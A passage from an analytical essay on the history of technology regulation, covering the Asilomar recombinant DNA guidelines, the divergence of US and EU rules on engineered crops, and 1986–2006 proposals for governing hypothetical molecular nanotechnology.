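| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants without known pathogens or toxins | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

In January 1977, a researcher who wanted to clone a mixture of monkey DNA had to use EK2 bacteria in one of the few P4 laboratories, because nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval. Bird DNA required EK2 bacteria in a P3 laboratory. A researcher who first purified a single bird gene to 99 percent and showed it to be harmless could lower one of the two barriers by one step.

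To qualify as EK2, a host and vector had to meet a survival limit. As NIH later worded it in *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, no more than one host cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going under conditions imitating the natural environment. It made no difference whether the cell survived or passed the DNA to another bacterium. The largest number of survivors one would expect is therefore:

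*number of bacteria released × 1/100,000,000*

Singer estimates that a typical laboratory accident releases a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. With 1,000 bacteria, the limit allows one survivor in every 100,000 such accidents. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, and if someone poured that down a drain, the limit would allow 10,000 survivors. Weakened bacteria gave good protection against a splash, but protecting against the loss of a whole flask also required physical barriers. This is one reason the guidelines banned cultures of more than 10 litres if the recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless the committee granted an exception.

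The first strain to pass was χ1776, which Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, a member of the NIH committee, had built to need nutrients it would seldom find outside a laboratory and to die in bile. Any survivors would also face competition. NIH's draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), gives the example of a new organism that makes up 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival. It calculates that the organism's share would fall to one in a million in 207 generations, or a little over eight days if the rival divides every hour. The argument fails if the foreign gene helps the bacterium, as a gene for antibiotic resistance does in a patient taking antibiotics. Putting resistance genes into bacteria was the first experiment on the 1974 letter's list.

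### What the organisers left out

Many people at Asilomar worried about biological weapons, but the organisers ruled the subject out. They expected discussing it to cause an alarmist overreaction and maintained that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). In July 1975, five months after the meeting, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's general counsel confirmed in writing to David Baltimore, one of the organisers, that the convention prohibited making recombinant DNA for weapons. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was setting up a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics.

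In its 1976 environmental statement, NIH devoted a single paragraph to deliberate misuse. It called the discussion of sabotage hypothetical because nobody knew whether genetic engineering could produce a dangerous agent. The same uncertainty applied to accidents, yet NIH wrote detailed rules for them. It had more expertise to draw on there, because microbiologists had decades of experience in keeping germs inside laboratories but very little in stopping colleagues or governments who meant harm. Most rules on the misuse of biological research came after 2001.

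The organisers did not exclude ethics entirely, since they included a session on ethical and legal concerns. But one of the four non-scientists at Asilomar recalls, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that their task was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped, which is still a concern about accidents. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, wrote that Asilomar concentrated "on the means, not the ends" and left out human genetic modification and abuse of the research. NIH also left the modification of humans for "a variety of forums" to discuss later.

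Economic questions were also handled separately. In 1977 NIH consulted on who should own inventions made with its money, in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support*. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms and told opponents to take their moral objections to Congress. That year the Bayh–Dole Act also made it easier for universities to own and license what they discovered with federal grants. South Seattle Emerald connects the act to a rush of venture capital and a new secrecy among biologists, and questions whether a meeting like Asilomar could happen today, because nearly everyone invited would have money at stake.

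### Self-regulation that worked, or a narrowed debate

Berg thought the meeting had succeeded, and wrote in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA without a reported accident. Either good rules or a small danger could explain that record, but research from the late 1970s points mainly to a small danger. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K12 could not readily become an epidemic pathogen. Scientists then tested one of the feared combinations by giving mice bacteria that carried a single copy of a tumour virus's DNA, and the mice did not become infected. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so most such genes would not work in *E. coli* by accident. NIH relaxed its guidelines in several steps from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed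 no federal approval.

This record is encouraging for anyone worried by Collingridge's dilemma. The guidelines began strict and cost fairly little, and NIH relaxed them as knowledge grew. It could do so because guidelines are much easier to amend than statutes. The scientists bound by the rules also pressed for this, with good evidence. The episode is not evidence that tightening rules that began too loose would have been as easy.

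The critics object mainly to the questions the scientists chose. Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher who sat on a citizens' review board and later on the NIH committee, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the scientists had turned a dispute about the aims and control of research into a technical problem that they were best qualified to solve. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that Asilomar's legacy is this approach to self-regulation rather than any specific rule. Scientists still cite the meeting as a model for governing themselves, and nanotechnology enthusiasts later based their own guidelines on it. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, made a related argument with Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), that experts who decide at the start which risks count also decide what the public may sensibly discuss.

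Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, support part of this criticism. In the summer of 1976, the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of residents, including Krimsky. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead at P3 under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. Including the public changed the safety rules only slightly. But the council had asked the board only about hazards to health, so its findings don't show what residents would have decided about weapons, patents or the purposes of the research. The question put to such bodies seems to have mattered more than their membership. Britain put trade unionists and representatives of the public on its national advisory group in 1976, and its laboratories still worked under much the same kind of containment.

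About three hundred people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The organisers responded to much of the criticism by putting biological weapons on the programme, along with artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, organisms meant for release and how people frame the future of biotechnology. They also invited social scientists and others from outside the laboratory. The 1975 meeting had produced a single set of rules, but this time groups of participants drew up separate "entreaties", which others could sign if they agreed. The broader agenda and guest list probably made agreement harder, and in 2025 no single funder could have made an agreement a condition of nearly everyone's grants.

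### From the laboratory to the field

Containment could not work for crops, which are useful only outdoors. The 1976 guidelines banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms but acknowledged that someone would eventually need to test one outside. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect plants from frost. The campaigner Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the agency had not properly assessed its environmental effects. Companies wanted a clearer route to market than a research funder's committee could offer.

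The White House responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Congress passed no new law. The framework divided products among agencies that already regulated similar ones. The Department of Agriculture covered possible plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency covered pesticides and new microbes, and the Food and Drug Administration covered food and medicines. Officials were to judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, regardless of how it was made. Since 1992, companies have voluntarily consulted the FDA about new food crops.

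The European Community took the opposite approach. Its April 1990 directive on deliberate release applied to any organism whose genes had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or recombination. Anyone who wanted to release or sell such an organism had to submit a risk assessment to a national authority, and other member states could object. The directive exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations.

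Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, call the result irrational. Breeders have produced herbicide-resistant crops by both genetic engineering and mutagenesis. Europe requires authorisation, labelling and tracing only for the engineered crops, although mutagenesis is less precise and likely to cause many unknown mutations. The EU's own scientific advisers thought engineered foods were probably even safer than conventional ones. This argument is strong if the rules are meant to keep food safe. It is weaker against people who object to a few companies owning seed, or who want to know how farmers produced their food, because testing the product cannot settle those questions. Marchant and colleagues themselves criticise American regulators and courts for refusing to weigh such concerns.

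### Product and process up to 2026

American practice never fully matched the product principle. Under its 1987 rule, the Department of Agriculture generally reviewed an engineered plant if the developer had used DNA from a listed plant pest. Most developers had, because the usual method uses a soil bacterium that causes plant tumours. In 2011 the Scotts company made a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass by shooting DNA into its cells, without using pest DNA, and the department decided it had no authority over the grass. The same grass would have needed a permit if it had contained one regulatory sequence from a plant virus.

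Europe came to apply its process rule much more strictly. The European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize for cultivation in early 1997, although most member governments opposed it. After October 1998 the EU approved no new modified crops until 2004, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new approvals. Laws passed in 2001 and 2003 added monitoring after sale, tracing, and labels on food in which more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient is genetically modified. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the delay in approvals had broken trade rules. Since 2015 any member state has been able to ban its farmers from growing a modified crop, even for social or economic reasons. European farmers grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In the United States, modified varieties cover more than 90 percent of the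 land planted with maize, soybeans and cotton.

Gene editing can change a few letters of DNA without leaving foreign DNA behind, and the American and European systems treated it differently. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture told the developer of a mushroom edited to brown slowly that the mushroom needed no permit. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that edited plants are genetically modified organisms, and that the mutagenesis exemption covers only older methods with a long safety record. Under that ruling, the mushroom would have needed full authorisation in the EU.

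The two systems have since moved closer. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a law that divides edited plants into two categories. Plants with only a limited number of changes that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding will be exempt from most of the rules once an authority has verified that they qualify, though seed sellers will have to label them. Plants with more extensive changes remain under the old system, as do those edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide. Patents were among the hardest issues in the talks, and the deal requires developers to disclose theirs. The new rules apply only two years after the law enters into force, so in December 2026 the older law still governs edited plants. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture adopted a rule in 2020 that exempted many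 edited plants and put more weight on traits. A federal court struck it down in December 2024, which brought back the 1987 rule and its focus on pest DNA.

### Why the two systems split

The most familiar explanation is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The British government assured the public for years that the disease could not spread from cattle to people, then admitted in March 1996 that it probably had. Marchant and colleagues describe lasting damage to the credibility of British regulators. The first large shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe that autumn. BSE therefore explains the hostility of the late 1990s well, but it cannot explain a directive that the Community adopted in 1990. The United States had its own food scandal in 2000, when StarLink maize, approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products,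 but the 1986 framework stayed in place. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody could show that StarLink had made anyone ill, whereas the human form of BSE killed 178 people in Britain.

Trade interests also favored the process rule, since American companies and farmers sold most of the modified seed and grain and European farmers competed with them. But Europe's large chemical companies were developing modified crops too, and they lobbied against the rule and lost. The EU also kept importing modified soybeans for animal feed, which suits its livestock farmers but would be odd if the policy were meant to keep American produce out.

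Party politics helps explain both dates. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation and wanted American biotechnology to lead. In West Germany, the Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983 and made genetic engineering a national issue. When the five governments announced their blockade in 1999, Greens headed the environment ministries in two of them, France and Italy.

Institutions probably explain most of the original choice. The United States had three established agencies with broad powers, so the White House could coordinate them without going to Congress. The European Community had no comparable agencies, and its members were beginning to regulate separately. Denmark passed a gene technology law in 1986. In 1989 a German court stopped the Hoechst company from running an insulin plant because parliament had passed no law permitting genetic engineering. To keep a common market,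 the Community needed a common law, and a law about a technology has to define it. The Commission's environment department led the drafting of the rules on release, over the objections of officials responsible for industry and research. Voting rules later kept the system strict, because governments rarely mustered the large majority needed either to approve a crop or to reject it. England, which had suffered most from BSE, left the EU and passed a law easing its rules on edited plants in 2023, before the EU did. This suggests the voting system did more than the memory of BSE to keep Europe's rules in place.

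The United States and Europe both started from the Asilomar framing of 1975, so it cannot explain why their rules split. The NIH guidelines were process rules that applied to DNA "joined together in cell-free systems", and European governments wrote similar ones. The United States later abandoned that approach, at least in principle, and Europe kept it. The Asilomar framing may help to explain why regulators in both systems asked whether an organism was safe but seldom asked how it would affect farmers' livelihoods. Europe recognised effects on livelihoods only in 2015, as a reason for individual countries to opt out.

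There is a stronger case that the framings of the 1980s influenced the rules. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff found that American officials saw biotechnology as a source of products, British officials saw it as a process with its own uncertainties, and Germans debated a programme in which the state and industry would reshape society. The dispute in Brussels nearly meets the test that Parsons proposed, because officials in the same organisation wanted different rules and one side won. But environment and industry officials also had different duties and allies, so their ideas can't be separated from their interests.

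The evidence that the 1990 wording mattered later is firmer. The Community wrote it two decades before anyone edited a plant with modern tools, but judges had to use its terms to classify edited plants in 2018. The wording still left room for choice, since one of the court's own advisers had recommended a more lenient reading. Politicians also agreed to change the law once enough of them wanted edited crops. Early framing seems to have had a modest effect on this split. It set the categories that people later argued over, and these took years to change, but institutions and party politics did more to decide how strict the rules would be.

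## Molecular nanotechnology, 1986–2006: plans for all three harms at once

Genetic engineers can make only what living cells can make. In the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines without that limit. Cells already contain molecular machinery: enzymes join and split other molecules, and ribosomes build proteins from instructions copied from DNA. Drexler's "assembler" would work similarly, but its programmable arm could position reactive molecules to make things no cell can, such as diamond machine parts. Assemblers could build more assemblers, and many working together could build large objects.

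As of December 2026, nobody has built an assembler, and molecular manufacturing is still hypothetical. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small American campaign group, saw "very little doubt" that it would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years, according to the FAS Public Interest Report's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, that his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) argued only that such manufacturing was possible in principle. Some chemists doubted that it was possible at all. Its advocates were therefore planning before the technology existed, at the earliest possible point in Collingridge's dilemma.

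### Three harms from one machine

All three worries arose because a molecular factory would be able to make almost anything, including copies of itself. *Molecular Manufacturing*, a Dartmouth College article, gives an example of how fast the copying could go. If a factory takes one day to build a duplicate, and every duplicate does the same, after 30 days there are 2^30 factories, or just over a billion.

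In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to live outdoors and eat almost anything could spread like pollen, outcompete real bacteria and destroy the biosphere within days. This became known as the "gray goo" problem, although the machines need not be gray or gooey.

The same speed would help a government that wanted weapons. It could design them in advance on computers, then mass-produce them within days of building its first assembler. It could also release programmable artificial germs or fill a country with tiny surveillance devices. Destroying the Earth with nuclear weapons would take masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, but replicators could do it starting from a speck made of common elements. Regulators of molecular manufacturing would therefore have no key material to restrict, as they do with uranium.

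Drexler expected economic upheaval because replicating assemblers could make nearly everything without human labour, and because countries that could make everything at home would have little reason to trade. Governments have always needed people as workers and taxpayers, and he warned that a dictatorship with assemblers could do without them and might kill them.

*Engines of Creation* still gave the economy little space. Drexler listed the coming social upheavals in one paragraph and left them to other writers, because he considered "the survival of life and liberty" more fundamental. That priority is reasonable if the catastrophes are likely, but it meant his detailed proposals dealt with accidents and abuse.

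### Buying time for defences

Drexler assumed that some group, probably under a government's control, would build assemblers first. He called it the "leading force" and asked what it should do if its intentions were good.

Drexler thought developers could prevent accidents fairly easily. They could keep replicators behind several walls or in space, add counters that stopped them after a fixed number of copies, and make them depend on synthetic "vitamins" not found in nature. The replicators would carry several copies of their instructions and compare them to correct errors. If an error got through, the replicator would probably fail, as most computer programs do when someone changes them at random, so it would not evolve.

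Theft and misuse worried him more, because there the designer faces intelligent opponents. His main answer was to give people most of what they wanted in a safer form. "Limited assemblers" would make only the products built into their programming, such as houses, cars or computers, and would either be unable to copy themselves or stop after a set number of copies. With cheap goods available, fewer people would have a reason to steal or develop an unrestricted assembler.

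Researchers would still need unrestricted assemblers, so Drexler proposed sealing them inside laboratories about the size of a thumb. The working space would be no wider than a human hair but could hold millions of assemblers. A researcher would control the laboratory from a computer and see the results on a screen. Layers of sensors, a strong diamond shell and a small incendiary charge would surround the working space. Any attempt to break in or out would set off the charge and destroy the contents. Only information could leave. If a researcher invented something useful, the public would review its safety before anyone programmed limited assemblers to make it.

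The weakness of sealed laboratories is that they would let anyone develop dangerous replicators and take the plans home, because a tested weapon design is also information. The plans would be harmless as long as every assembler outside the laboratories was limited, but they would be ready to use as soon as somebody built an unrestricted one.

Drexler expected this to happen eventually. He suggested that the leading force destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers, so that others would have to repeat the work, but he called this a delaying tactic. He thought only worldwide policing on a totalitarian scale could permanently prevent independent development, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as the replicators.

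He wanted the delay to provide time to build "active shields", automated defences that would find and destroy hostile replicators as white blood cells attack bacteria. Teams would compete inside sealed laboratories, some designing attackers and others designing shields. The shields would then be tested in space before being used on Earth. Just as an immune system is far more complicated than a bacterium, a shield would be more complicated than the replicators it was meant to stop. It would therefore take longer to develop, and without regulation the dangerous machines would come first.

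Drexler returned to the subject in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), written with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. One chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, expresses much less worry about gray goo. It compares a replicator that can live in the wild to a car that forages for fuel in a forest. Nobody would build such a car by mistake, and it would be worse at ordinary driving. Factory replicators would likewise be simpler and cheaper if they ran on special chemicals, so the chapter proposes a design rule of never building one that can use an abundant natural compound as fuel. It concludes that abuse is the "chief danger".

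The chapter recommends loose rules that cause little trouble for honest researchers but make dangerous work very difficult, since tight rules would drive people underground. It also proposes that researchers use sealed laboratories remotely. Someone in Texas could run experiments in Maine, and the laboratory would keep its customers' work secret while assuring regulators that nothing except information had left. The chapter predicts that somebody will eventually escape any system of control. The main purpose of regulation, according to the Foresight Institute text, "must be to buy time" for defences.

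### The Foresight Guidelines

Drexler and Peterson had set up the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. In February 1999 it held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, to write rules for developers, using the guidelines that followed Asilomar as a model. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) contains the sixth version of these rules.

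The central rule is that nobody should build an autonomous replicator. The guidelines define this as a device that contains both the machinery to build another like itself and the instructions for doing so. A designer can therefore make a replicator safer by taking away one of the things it needs:

- In a "broadcast architecture", the machine stores no instructions of its own. A computer outside sends them in encrypted form, one step at a time, and copying stops when the signal stops.
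- In a "vitamin architecture", the machine needs a fuel or ingredient that does not occur in nature, so any that escape soon run out.

The second idea resembles the nutrient-dependent bacteria of 1976. Engineers would have an advantage over biologists because they would be designing a machine from scratch instead of trying to disable an organism that had evolved to survive. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recommends designs that do not compete with living things for resources. For example, an assembler might take its carbon from a simple gas such as acetylene and be unable to extract it from plants.

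By 2006 the guidelines had gone further, after Drexler and Phoenix showed in a paper how a factory might work without free-moving replicators. Specialised tools fixed in place would make small parts, and larger tools would join them. A tool removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. If this is right, gray goo was never a necessary risk of molecular manufacturing, and someone would have to make it deliberately.

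From 2004 the guidelines were three scorecards, one each for professionals, companies and governments. Users would score their own compliance with each item from 0 to 5. This might have helped a careful laboratory find gaps in its procedures, but nobody would check the scores, and the Foresight Institute, unlike NIH, had no research grants to withhold. Jacobstein admits that organisations were reluctant to adopt a document that discussed long-term dangers and possible regulation, and that a sophisticated, determined adversary could get around most such rules.

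### Joy's case for giving up research

The workshop's members were still arguing about whether to publicise their draft when Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), made the subject famous. Joy argued that people should give up some lines of research altogether, which he called "relinquishment". Readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology, because he was a founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and had written software that much of the internet relied on.

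Joy first argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would eventually let small groups and even individuals cause catastrophes that only governments could cause before. In the twentieth century, a country needed rare materials, secret information or large plants to make weapons of mass destruction, but the new technologies would require only knowledge. Weapons made with them could also copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He thought governments could not confine the work to a place like Los Alamos, because companies were developing these technologies for ordinary customers.

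Joy then considered the defences and found them inadequate. A shield able to hunt replicators throughout the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. Shields would probably also come too late, because destructive uses are easier to develop than constructive ones. Joy had learned from decades of trying to make software reliable that engineers overestimate their own designs. Moving into space would leave most people behind and might take the danger along.

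If no defence is likely to work, and nobody can take knowledge back after it has spread, then the only time to act is before anyone has it. Joy accepted that this would mean losing valuable products, including treatments for disease, but he thought the loss was justified because the alternative might be extinction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. That figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check, but the argument works with much smaller numbers, because people reasonably give up large benefits to avoid even a small chance of losing everything.

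Joy also thought relinquishment was practical. The United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, because the weapons were hard to develop but easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. International treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed. Checking that companies had stopped dangerous research would require inspection of laboratories and computer networks on a scale never tried before, new protection for trade secrets, an ethical oath for scientists and engineers, and people willing to report their colleagues. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

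Joy's argument about defence is strong, and Drexler had conceded much of it by admitting that dangerous replicators would be easier to design than shields against them. Joy's precedent, the American decision to give up germ weapons, is weaker. The United States kept microbiology and gave up a weapon of doubtful military value that no company wanted to sell, while Joy was asking people to give up knowledge with enormous civilian uses. The Soviet Union also signed the biological weapons treaty but secretly expanded its programme.

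Joy thought that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it had not come by 2020. A ban on nanotechnology in 2000 would have stopped a good deal of useful research and, so far, would have prevented no disaster. This shows how much can be lost by relinquishing a technology because of a forecast, though it does not refute the general argument.

In May 2000, the month after his essay appeared, Joy went to a Foresight workshop session and suggested that the guidelines require developers to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, quotes a version of the guidelines with a milder provision, an insurance discount for organisations that certify their compliance. Insurance could work for a poisoned river or a burnt-out factory, but not for gray goo, since no company could pay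 for the loss of the biosphere and nobody would survive to make a claim. Joy cited a paper by David Forrest that made a similar point about liability, that a developer who actually had to bear the cost of that risk would never start.

### Reynolds's three futures

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, had taken part in the Monterey workshop. His article compares banning molecular manufacturing, restricting it to the military, and regulating it modestly while civilians do the research.

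He gives four reasons why a ban would fail:

- **Definition.** A ban on assemblers alone would leave legal nearly all the research that leads to them, and the final step would move underground. A ban broad enough to stop that research would also cover much of biotechnology and the manufacture of computer chips.
- **Concealment.** Researchers used computers and special microscopes, some of which they built themselves. Inspectors would find no enrichment plants or unusual chemicals, at least until the work was well advanced.
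- **Bureaucracy.** Honest scientists would have to get permission for anything close to the forbidden area, which would slow them down without exposing secret projects.
- **Perfection.** If a ban stopped 99.999 percent of the research, a few projects run by rogue states might still succeed, and law-abiding countries would have nothing to defend themselves with.

A military monopoly would at least leave one government with the knowledge to respond. Reynolds understood its appeal, since steamships and repeating rifles had given Western powers a similar advantage in the nineteenth century. His main cautionary example was the American law on atomic secrets, under which information could be "born classified". In 1953 a scientist who had worked on the wartime bomb wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission because he wanted an approved safe for weapons calculations he had been doing in his own laboratory.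 He had no security clearance and officials did not think he could get one, so under the law he should not have produced the results and was not allowed to look at them.

Reynolds argued that such a regime would cause more trouble in nanotechnology because experiments were cheaper and knowledge was more widespread. Secret programmes would also get less outside scrutiny, so their machines would probably be less safe. A defence department that controlled cures for cancer or ageing could offer them to its political supporters, and even a rumour that it was doing so might damage democracy.

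Reynolds preferred the third future. Laboratories working on replicators would use physical containment and designs that could not reproduce in the wild, as in genetic engineering. But he expected this to solve the smaller problem, because the real problem with nanotechnology "is not accident, but abuse". He proposed several partial measures against abuse. Governments could license the people who used the riskiest devices, although thieves and blackmailers get around similar rules for explosives. Export controls would help less than they had with nuclear technology. Designers could encrypt a machine's instructions, limit how many generations it could produce and make it keep a record of changes. He relied most on professional ethics, because a profession with good norms has thousands of members who may notice misconduct that no inspector would see.

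He also warned that very strict laws often produce little regulation. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had to regulate workplace poisons so strictly that, according to a 1990 count, it had controlled only ten substances.

Reynolds supported the third future with the example of biotechnology, which he called the most successful case of technology control in the twentieth century, but this evidence does not quite fit his diagnosis. The biotechnology guidelines dealt only with accidents, and professional norms did nothing to stop the Soviet weapons programme, whose scientists were working for their government. The record is good evidence that modest rules can let research flourish, but it provides little evidence about whether they can stop deliberate abuse.

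### How much a leaky ban is worth

The perfection argument was popular among opponents of a ban. Jacobstein made it too, with a ban that was 99.99 percent effective. Neither he nor Reynolds did the calculation, but it is short. Suppose *N* projects try to evade a ban and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

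*1 − (1 − p)^N*

If a ban has a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each of 10,000 independent projects, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent, so the ban is more likely than not to fail.

| Chance that a given project succeeds | 100 projects | 1,000 projects | 10,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knew. With 10,000 projects, replacing Jacobstein's 99.99 percent with Reynolds's 99.999 percent cuts the risk from 63 to 9.5 percent. Even at 99.99 percent, the risk would fall to 9.5 percent if only one in ten of the projects that escaped detection could solve the engineering problems of building a working assembler.

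Independence is the most doubtful assumption. All the projects would face the same inspectors and the same laws of physics, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the inspectors have a blind spot. If they have one, each project succeeds with probability 0.001, and otherwise none can. Each project's overall chance of success is still 0.0001, but the chance that at least one of the 10,000 succeeds falls to about 10 percent. When the ban does fail, though, about ten projects succeed at once. That would be dangerous, but not quite the outcome Reynolds feared, in which one rogue state has a monopoly.

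A few governments may matter more than ten thousand amateurs, because governments can protect their own laboratories from inspection. If five governments each had an independent 20 percent chance of building assemblers in secret, the chance that at least one would do so is 67 percent. This supports the conclusion that a ban would not stop every project, but it also suggests a different remedy, because five governments can negotiate with and monitor each other far more easily than ten thousand amateurs can.

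Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, expected a second independent project to be far easier than the first. News that the technology was possible would encourage others, and stolen designs would help them.

Advocates of built-in safeguards relied on the same assumption for the opposite purpose. If three safeguards each fail independently once in a thousand times, all three fail together once in a billion. But if they share a design error, all three may fail together once in a thousand times. Drexler knew this and recommended that different teams design the safeguards separately.

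The other assumption, that a single success is enough for disaster, may be true of a weapon that copies itself. But harms such as lost jobs or ordinary crime grow with the number of people using a technology, so a ban that stopped 99.99 percent of use would prevent nearly all of them, along with nearly all the benefits.

A ban that only causes delay may still be worth having. If the chance that somebody succeeds in any given year is 20 percent without a ban and 2 percent with one, the ban raises the average wait from 5 years to 50. It also raises the chance of 25 years without a success from 0.4 percent to about 60 percent. Drexler wanted regulation for much the same reason. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* suggests that smaller abuses would probably give some warning before a devastating one.

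Whether the delay helps depends on how people use it. A ban on all research would also stop work on shields, so the 25 years might end with the world no better prepared. A country that ignored the ban might also take the lead. Jacobstein mentioned China, which was already training many nanotechnology researchers. The case for delay is therefore strongest when a rule slows attackers more than defenders, as sealed laboratories were meant to do. Joy would have replied that waiting for a shield is pointless if the shield is as dangerous as the weapon. He and Drexler disagreed more about whether a safe defence was possible than about whether people would evade a ban.

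### The restricted nanofactory

Phoenix and his colleague Mike Treder, who ran CRN, thought Reynolds had treated regulation as a single scale from none to a total ban. They proposed controlling the manufacturing machines and their products separately.

Their "personal nanofactory" would be about the size of a microwave oven. Its molecular tools would be fastened inside and depend on its power supply, so none could escape and reproduce. It would make a product only if the design carried a valid cryptographic signature from a central library, and each use would require permission from a central controller. The factory could also report its location and any attempt to open it, and it would disable itself permanently if anyone disconnected it. Each design could have its own conditions, such as a doctor's request for some medical tools or a payment for a commercial design.

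The factory could make copies of itself for anyone who wanted one, because every copy would have the same restrictions. People could also invent things freely by combining ready-made blocks, each 1,000 atoms long on every side. A block might hold a motor or a computer, but nothing that could manipulate molecules, so no combination of blocks would make a new factory. Phoenix and Treder thought even children could use such a system safely. More powerful products would need a qualified designer and an individual review, similar to the licensing of a medicine.

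Phoenix and Treder believed that the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", and pointed to the encryption in smart cards and digital phones and to the copy protection then coming into use for music and films. Copy protection is a poor source of reassurance, because hackers had broken it on DVDs in 1999 and their program spread around the world. A film studio can survive such a breach, but Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that anyone who beat the restrictions on one nanofactory could use it to make unrestricted ones and hand out copies. The design also gives great power to whoever runs the central controller, who could decide what everyone on Earth may make.

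CRN worried almost as much about too much restriction as about too little. It argued that if governments kept nanofactories from the public, demand would support a black market or an independent project, and smuggled factories would have no restrictions. CRN therefore wanted its restricted version to be widely and cheaply available as soon as the technology existed. The group's list of eleven risks, in KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), ends with a preference for one early and "closely guarded" international programme to develop the technology.

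CRN's plan is close to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, but that plan could rely on controlling uranium. A nanofactory would run on common carbon compounds, so CRN had no such material to control, and its programme would have to develop the technology first and stay ahead of others.

Phoenix also sketched an organisation to run the system, in the Foresight Institute's *Administering Nanotechnology*. He argued that security, commerce and the free exchange of information each have their own ethics, drawing partly on the writer Jane Jacobs, and that any group left out of the administration would try to sabotage it. The organisation would therefore have three branches:

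- The "Guardian" branch, with representatives of the main industrial countries, would put safety first and be willing to use secrecy and force.
- The "Commercial" branch, a sort of industrial consortium, would look for efficiency and profit.
- The "Librarian" branch would defend open information and free designs.

Each branch would work out its own answer to a question, such as whether people may make mind-altering drugs at home, and the three would then negotiate. Together they would certify products, inspect military programmes and settle disputes over designs. The plan takes into account that a body run only by security officials would probably ban too much, and that one run only by companies might charge too much. But it has no rule for settling disagreements between the branches. Phoenix thought the branches' members would need unusual humility.

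The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) publicly called for such an administration in October 2003. In *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), Treder said that creating it might take as long as twenty years and that the technology could arrive sooner. No government took up the proposal. Governments that regulated nanotechnology over the next few years wrote rules about the safety of tiny particles.

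When the group published a design study for the nanofactory, Treder summed up its view of the danger: "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might" (Foresight Institute, *Nanofactory design study prompts concern*).

### An economy with little left to make

Advocates wrote about economic disruption throughout these twenty years, but mostly to predict it. Another chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, on the Foresight Institute's website, predicted that small workshops would take business from large manufacturers, as personal computers had taken it from mainframe makers. It also linked economic disruption to security. A country that could make everything it needed would have little to fear from sanctions, and export controls would hardly slow its rearmament. Weaker trade would also leave countries with fewer ties just when they needed to agree on arms control.

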